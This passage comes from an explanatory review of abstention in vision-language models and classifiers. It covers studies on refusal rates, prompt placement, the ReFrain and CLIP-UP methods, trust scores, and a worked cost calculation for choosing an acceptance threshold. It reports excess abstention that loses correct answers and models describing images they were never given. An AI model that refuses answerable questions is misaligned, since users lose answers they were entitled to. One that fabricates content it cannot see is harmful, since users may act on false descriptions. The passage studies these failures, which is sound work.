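Permitting the models to abstain and asking them to reason step by step each had almost no effect. Describing penalties for wrong answers helped Claude a great deal, with little downside. The checking agent produced the most abstention, but Claude then got about 22 fewer answers right per 100 answerable questions. Allowing up to three rounds of checking instead of one raised GPT-5's share of right answers to 59.1% but lowered its correct abstentions to 45.8%.

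More abstention doesn't always mean better judgment. With a checking agent, the smaller model Qwen 2.5-32B-VL abstained on 56.2% of the unanswerable questions, but its best result on a measure that combines answerable and unanswerable questions was no better than chance. Madhusudhan and colleagues also found that models tended to abstain when evidence was missing but to answer when it was damaged or contradictory. But in the *Mirage* tests, models often described images they hadn't been given, so the wording of the question evidently matters even when evidence is missing.

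Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, varied the instructions while keeping the images and questions the same. Without extra instructions, InternVL3-8B refused 26.6% of unanswerable questions. An instruction to refuse when the image lacked evidence raised this rate by 38.9 percentage points when placed before the question and 30.8 when placed after it. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rise was 30.3 points with the instruction before the question and 45.2 with it after. Moving the instruction made InternVL3-8B switch between answering and refusing on 13.7% of the questions, although its overall refusal rate differed by only 8.1 points.

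Further training increased refusals more than instructions did, but some responses then contained both a refusal and an attempted answer. A test might count such a response as an abstention, even though a user might still act on the answer.

The drawbacks of abstention are clearest when researchers track individual answers. In *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, Zhang (2026) added abstention in several ways to one version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B that could already do its task. The test had 5,626 answerable multiple-choice questions and 5,052 unanswerable ones.

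| Method | Correct abstentions | Right answers lost | Mistakes corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.63% | – | – |
| ReFrain, no losses allowed in calibration | 61.94% | 0 | 0 |
| ReFrain, losses up to 0.5% allowed | 74.05% | 8 | 0 |
| CLIP-UP EmbLoRA, a trained method | 64.65% | 62 | 41 |
| Ordinary training to abstain | 87.47% | 140 | 33 |
| ReFrain's score, default threshold | 92.16% | 298 | 0 |

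CLIP-UP's accuracy on answerable questions fell by only 0.37 percentage points, because 41 corrected mistakes offset most of the 62 correct answers it lost. A user who had relied on one of those 62 answers would see a new mistake, even though average accuracy barely changed.

Zhang's method, ReFrain, doesn't retrain the model. It uses a small linear classifier to estimate, from the logits for the model's first word, whether the question is answerable. If the estimate is below a threshold, the system replaces the answer with "none of the above". Zhang uses separate labelled questions to set the threshold as high as possible without exceeding a limit on lost right answers. The table's first and last results for this score differ only in the threshold, which raised the number of right answers lost from 0 to 298.

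ReFrain can't correct a wrong answer to an answerable question, and its limit applies to the calibration data, not necessarily to new questions. On a later test with new images, neither ReFrain threshold lost any of the model's right answers to 912 answerable questions. Ordinary training lost four right answers but corrected five wrong ones, and it correctly abstained 4.9 percentage points more often than the more permissive ReFrain threshold. Whether ReFrain is better therefore depends on the data and on how much a lost answer matters. Zhang's questions also always offered "none of the above" as an option, which ordinary questions don't.

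### Where each method has evidence

The table collects the evidence on the four main approaches for classifiers. "Untested" means none of these studies ran the test, though others may have.

| Method | Needs | Must a person judge? | Ordinary errors | Rubbish | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | The classifier's probabilities | No | Strong baseline under most shifts | Often detects random noise; fails on images found by searching for high confidence | Often high on mistakes |
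| LIME | Many runs of the classifier on altered copies | Yes | Exposes some bad reasons; no significant gain in people's accuracy over showing confidence | Static and nearly blank images untested; explanations of clothing pictures could look normal | Finds some local changes; unreliable on subtle ones |
| Trust score | Labelled training data and a distance | No | Good on small tables; mixed on images | Untested; the formula gives distant inputs a score near 1 | Untested |
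| Absolute-distance detectors | Training data, a distance and a threshold | No | Usually worse than confidence | Detect many foreign images; nearly blank images untested | Detect some fixed attacks; attackers who adapt evade most detectors |

### Choosing a threshold from costs

A good ranking of predictions doesn't determine which ones to accept, and Jiang and colleagues leave the choice of a threshold for the trust score open. The choice depends on what mistakes and referrals cost. Suppose referring a case to a person costs $5, accepting a wrong prediction costs $50, and the person is always right. Accepting a prediction with error probability q costs $50q on average, so the system should accept it if q is below 5/50, or 10%. If the classifier's confidence is calibrated, this means accepting predictions with confidence above 0.90.

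A trust score isn't a probability, so a developer has to estimate the error rates from labelled data. The table sorts 1,000 invented validation predictions into five groups by score. The last column gives the total cost if the system accepts that group and every group above it and refers the rest.

| Group | Predictions | Mistakes | Error rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 200 | 2 | 1% | $4,100 |
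| Second | 200 | 6 | 3% | $3,400 |
| Third | 200 | 16 | 8% | $3,200 |
| Fourth | 200 | 40 | 20% | $4,200 |
| Lowest scores | 200 | 90 | 45% | $7,700 |

Referring everything would cost $5,000. The cheapest policy accepts the top three groups, which results in 24 mistakes and 400 referrals. If a mistake cost $200 instead, the limit would be 2.5%, and the system should accept only the top group.

Reviewers make mistakes too. If they get 20% of the referred cases wrong and a mistake costs $50, each referral costs an average of $5 + 0.20 × $50 = $15. This raises the limit to 30%, so the system should accept the fourth group as well. In the income-prediction experiment, people working alone were less accurate than the model in every confidence band, so referring low-confidence cases to them would have added mistakes.

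The threshold also depends on new inputs resembling the validation data. Suppose a broken camera adds 50 images of static, and the classifier gives them all scores in the highest group. That group now has 52 mistakes among 250 predictions, so its error rate rises from 1% to 20.8%, and the extra mistakes cost $2,500. Raising the threshold on the same score may not help, because the static could score higher than the real photographs.

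A separate distance detector might catch the static. If it wrongly rejects 5% of familiar inputs, it refers about 30 of the 600 predictions that the system would otherwise accept, which costs $150. Each image of static it catches saves $45, the cost of a mistake minus that of a referral, so the detector saves money overall once it catches four such images per 1,000 ordinary inputs. This calculation doesn't apply to attacks, because an attacker can keep searching for images that pass both checks, so the error rate can't be estimated from validation data.
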